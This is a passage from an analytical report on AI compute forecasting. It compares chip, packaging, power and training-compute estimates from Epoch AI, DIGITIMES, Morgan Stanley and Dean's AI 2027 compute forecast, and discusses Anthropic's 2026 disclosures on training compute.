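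Changes in coverage are harder to notice. *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* ("Server CPUs turn to CoWoS-like packaging", DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that TSMC is giving AI accelerators priority on its full CoWoS lines, so orders for server CPUs are moving to ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and Amkor. If CPUs had used 10% of TSMC's CoWoS wafers and all those orders moved elsewhere, accelerator output could rise by 11% with no new capacity. An analyst who kept deducting 10% for CPUs would miss that increase.

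An estimation method can also become inaccurate when a different input starts to limit production. If packaging capacity grew by 80% but substrate supply allowed only 40% more chips, an estimate based on packaging would be 29% too high, even if the method had been exactly right the year before.

### Forecasts of AI capabilities

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Dean attributed 1.35-fold a year to better chips and 1.65-fold to greater production. For the production figure, Dean assumed that packaging and HBM capacity would each double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer packages and taller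 memory stacks are harder to make.

The table compares the forecast with totals based on Epoch AI's sales data. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 and 2027 are extrapolations at 2.5-fold growth a year.

| End of year | Dean (H100e) | Based on Epoch AI's data (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 50 million |
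| 2027 | 100 million | 125 million |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low, but partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from a higher level in 2023 and expected slower growth. Most of the gap in 2023 comes from chips made before that year, which Dean put at about 2 million H100e. That estimate, equivalent to more than 6 million A100s, is probably too high, and Epoch AI's data cover little before 2022.

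Dean's forecast of 18 million seemed too high against Epoch AI's first sales total, but Epoch AI has since revised that total upward, and the forecast now seems too low.

Dean thought logic wafers were very unlikely to limit production before 2028, whereas Chiam and colleagues considered 3 nm wafers the main bottleneck by March 2026. This mistake did not make Dean's forecast too high, since output in 2026 still seems to be ahead of it. If the extrapolation above holds, the stock will pass 100 million H100e around October 2027, about three months before Dean's date. If the estimate of the current level is 17% too high, the stock will pass 100 million in December.

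To forecast capabilities from chip numbers, Dean also had to estimate how much of the stock the leading developer would use. He forecast that this developer's compute would grow 40-fold by the end of 2027, with the stock growing tenfold and the developer's share of it fourfold. The forecast looks reasonable so far. Dean estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024. At the forecast's growth rate of 3.4 times a year, it would have had 1.56 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.74 million. Epoch AI expects roughly another fourfold increase in 2026, based on outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year. That would be about 7 million H100e, or 14% of the world's stock. Dean expected the leading developer to have 15–20% at the end of 2027.

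The last steps depend much less on chip counts. Dean projected that 6% of the leading company's compute could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed. If the stock were two-thirds of the forecast, it could run about 670,000 copies, which would hardly change the scenario. Dean called the production and distribution estimates informed but uncertain, and said the later estimates depended far more on the scenario's rapid progress.

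Epoch AI's earlier study of whether scaling could continue to 2030 started from much poorer data. Dean quotes its ranges for the beginning of 2024 as 150,000–600,000 H100e each for Meta and Microsoft and 400,000–1.4 million each for Google and Amazon. A fourfold range is too wide for most purposes, but it is tolerable in a forecast for 2030 because, at a seven-month doubling time, it covers only 14 months of growth, or seven months on either side of the middle.

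Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), simulates how AI investment affects the whole economy. Investment buys chips and pays for research, which together increase "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can automate more tasks. This raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI investment.

Chip estimates can help set such a model's starting stock and the price of compute. Errors in the starting stock matter even less once software progress is included. If chips grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold, and a starting stock estimate 1.5 times too high would shift a forecast date by 2.4 months. An error in the rate of software progress could easily matter more. *GATE* reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, which Epoch AI lists among the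 model's limitations.

### Forecasts of electricity use

The 4.1 million Hoppers that de Vries-Gao estimated from packaging capacity can draw up to 2.9 gigawatts, excluding the rest of the server and cooling. After accounting for these, other companies' chips and further growth in packaging, he projected that AI's power demand could reach 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

No one has measured the actual figure, but later estimates allow a rough comparison:

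- The Decoder reported Epoch AI's figure of over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100e. That is about 670 watts each, close to the 700 watts of an H100 alone, so it probably leaves out servers and cooling.
- Dean's forecast for 2025 was 15 gigawatts.
- Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, puts global AI data-centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If data centres use 60–80% of their capacity on average, they draw 18–24 gigawatts.

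OpenAI's disclosed power provides another check on De Vries-Gao's projection. Epoch AI converted that power into compute using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year, which implies about 1,090 watts per H100e. At that rate, the world's 20 million H100e would need about 22 gigawatts of capacity. The projection therefore looks about right for the capacity needed to run every chip sold, but too high for actual power demand, since several million H100e were not yet running.

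Energy forecasts also have to allow for newer chips doing more computation per watt. Dean expected the power needed per H100e to fall from 1,000 watts in 2024 to 550 in 2027. With 100 million H100e in use, Dean's total is 62 gigawatts. Using the 2024 figure with the same chip estimate would give 100 gigawatts.

### A forecast from 2023

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Its argument included an extrapolation of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 50% growth a year.

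Nvidia reports this revenue, so there was no error in the starting level of about $15 billion in fiscal 2023. Growth of 50% a year would have taken it to $51 billion in fiscal 2026, but the actual figure was $193.7 billion, 3.8 times as high. For fiscal 2027, the extrapolation gives $76 billion, while Nvidia's results and its forecast for the last quarter imply about $393 billion, 5.2 times as high. At 50% a year, revenue would not have passed $193.7 billion until fiscal 2030.

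Correcting this part of the forecast alone would not have changed its conclusion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities to get 0.4%, including a 46% chance that the world would massively expand its production of chips and power. Raising the 46% to 100% gives a result of 0.9%, still below their headline figure of 1%.

They also thought the number of chips needed could be anywhere from about 100,000 silicon wafers' worth to a billion, a 10,000-fold range. Production that doubles every nine months would take ten years to grow that much. Better chip estimates could not make up for so much uncertainty about demand.

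### Supply in 2027 and beyond

Forecasts for 2027 count different things, so they can look inconsistent even when they agree. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) ("TSMC to lead packaging of high-end computing chips in 2027") forecasts 26 million high-end cloud accelerators, almost the same as the firm's October figure. Morgan Stanley forecasts 2.68 million CoWoS wafers, nearly twice its July estimate for 2026.

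Two others count servers. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) ("Global AI server shipments to reach 4.65 million in 2027") forecasts that over 40% of those servers will contain Google's TPUs. Lee's *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion* (2026) reports a forecast of 5.4 million servers from MIC, a Taiwanese research institute. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) ("CoWoS capacity reportedly at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027") relies on TSMC's suppliers for its figure on packaging capacity.

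| Forecast for 2027 | What it counts | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES: 26 million | High-end cloud accelerators | TSMC packages 85.8% of them, and other companies the remaining 3.7 million |
| Morgan Stanley: 2.68 million | CoWoS wafers, probably including those for CPUs and switches | Packaging companies nearly double their output in a year |
| DIGITIMES: at least 200,000 a month | TSMC's CoWoS capacity | TSMC finishes its new plants on time and places the equipment orders it has indicated |
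| DIGITIMES: 4.65 million | AI servers | Demand for AI agents outweighs high interest rates, tariffs, and shortages of power and substrates |
| MIC: 5.4 million | AI servers | Shipments grow by 17.8% from about 4.6 million in 2026 |
| Dean: 60 million H100e | Computing capacity of the year's output | Packaging and memory remain the limits, and chips keep improving |

The packaging forecasts are fairly consistent with each other. If TSMC's capacity rises steadily from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000 during 2027, the company can process about 1.98 million wafers that year. Other companies would add 600,000 if they stayed at the 50,000 a month that Morgan Stanley expects them to reach by the end of 2026. The total of 2.58 million is 4% below the bank's figure.

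The wafer count is also consistent with the chip forecast. Morgan Stanley's May figures for 2026 average about 11 accelerators per CoWoS wafer across all wafers. At that rate, 2.68 million wafers would give 29.5 million accelerators. If every wafer held eight Rubins, they would give 21.4 million. DIGITIMES's forecast of 26 million is between the two.

Measured in computing power, the same DIGITIMES forecast is close to Dean's. It includes 9.1 million accelerators from Nvidia and 8 million from Google. At the average speeds Epoch AI estimates for 2026 (3.9 H100e for Nvidia's chips and 2.5 for recent TPUs), those chips would provide about 55 million H100e. If the other 8.8 million chips were only as fast as a Trainium2, the total would be 61 million. The total is likely to be higher, because Rubin will make up more of Nvidia's output.

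The server forecasts are easier to misread. DIGITIMES expects more TPU servers than Nvidia servers but more Nvidia chips than TPUs, which is possible because a TPU server holds fewer chips. A reader who mistook server shares for chip shares would conclude that Google will overtake Nvidia in chips a year earlier than DIGITIMES expects, though it may never do so.

Calculating growth from two different analysts' figures is also risky. DIGITIMES's figure of 9.1 million Nvidia accelerators for 2027 would be a 54% increase on Epoch AI's 5.9 million for 2026, but a 5% decrease from Morgan Stanley's May forecast of 9.6 million. The two base figures differ by more than the growth the analyst is trying to measure.

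Even if suppliers make all these chips, they may not run in 2027. DIGITIMES reports that power shortages have left North American AI data centres with a huge stock of unfinished projects. A forecast of electricity use or available compute based on chip sales would be too high, and the error would grow as the backlog grew.

Forecasters expect growth to slow after 2027, though they disagree about when and why. Dean expected wafer shortages to reduce growth in chip production from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in total compute, measured in gigawatts, will slow from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. It estimates that about 700 of these machines could make enough chips for 780–870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else. Half of that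 would be 390–430 gigawatts, just above its forecast of about 370.

If today's growth of 2.2-fold a year continued for five years, 30 gigawatts would become about 1,500, well beyond what all the EUV machines could supply. Slower growth would also make errors in the estimated level matter more. At 1.25-fold a year, compute takes about three years to double, so a level 1.5 times too high would shift a forecast date by 22 months instead of four.

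### From the stock to one model's training

Even with an exact count of the world's chips, forecasters would know little about how much compute went into a particular model. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish made the same point and said that some of the models had used considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs").

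An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the rate Dean assumes, 32,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That many chips is less than 3% of the 1.19 million H100e that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and 0.16% of the world's stock. An outsider who assumed that Anthropic spent a fifth of its compute on one model for 90 days would have estimated that the model took more than 7 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers also need compute for experiments, generating training data, other models and serving customers.

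In the discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, revised his own estimate within a day or so. He had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, or about 50,000 H100s' worth, but now thought 25,000 more likely. He had considered a fourfold cut in the number of operations, but the hardware estimate fell only by half because he also switched to 16-bit operations, which take an H100 twice as long. The same number of operations can therefore imply twice as many chips if they are 16-bit rather than 8-bit.

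Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions, and he thought Anthropic's largest models had probably used more than 10²⁶. The disclosure covers only one company, and McCandlish said Anthropic believed its training was more efficient than its competitors'.

These differences affect forecasts of how many models will exceed a regulatory threshold such as 10²⁶ operations. (Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ for models from large developers.) If developers train more small models and fewer large ones than expected, fewer models will cross the threshold, even if the forecast of total compute is correct. Epoch AI includes the distribution of compute among models as an uncertainty in its forecast.

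Training compute is an imperfect guide to capabilities. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. But their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan used this comparison to illustrate how much later reinforcement learning can add. McCandlish said much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, though compute remained an important foundation.

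Forecasters could better estimate how much of a company's total compute goes to training runs if developers disclosed how they divide their chips among uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of its own allocation, and the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from the inside.
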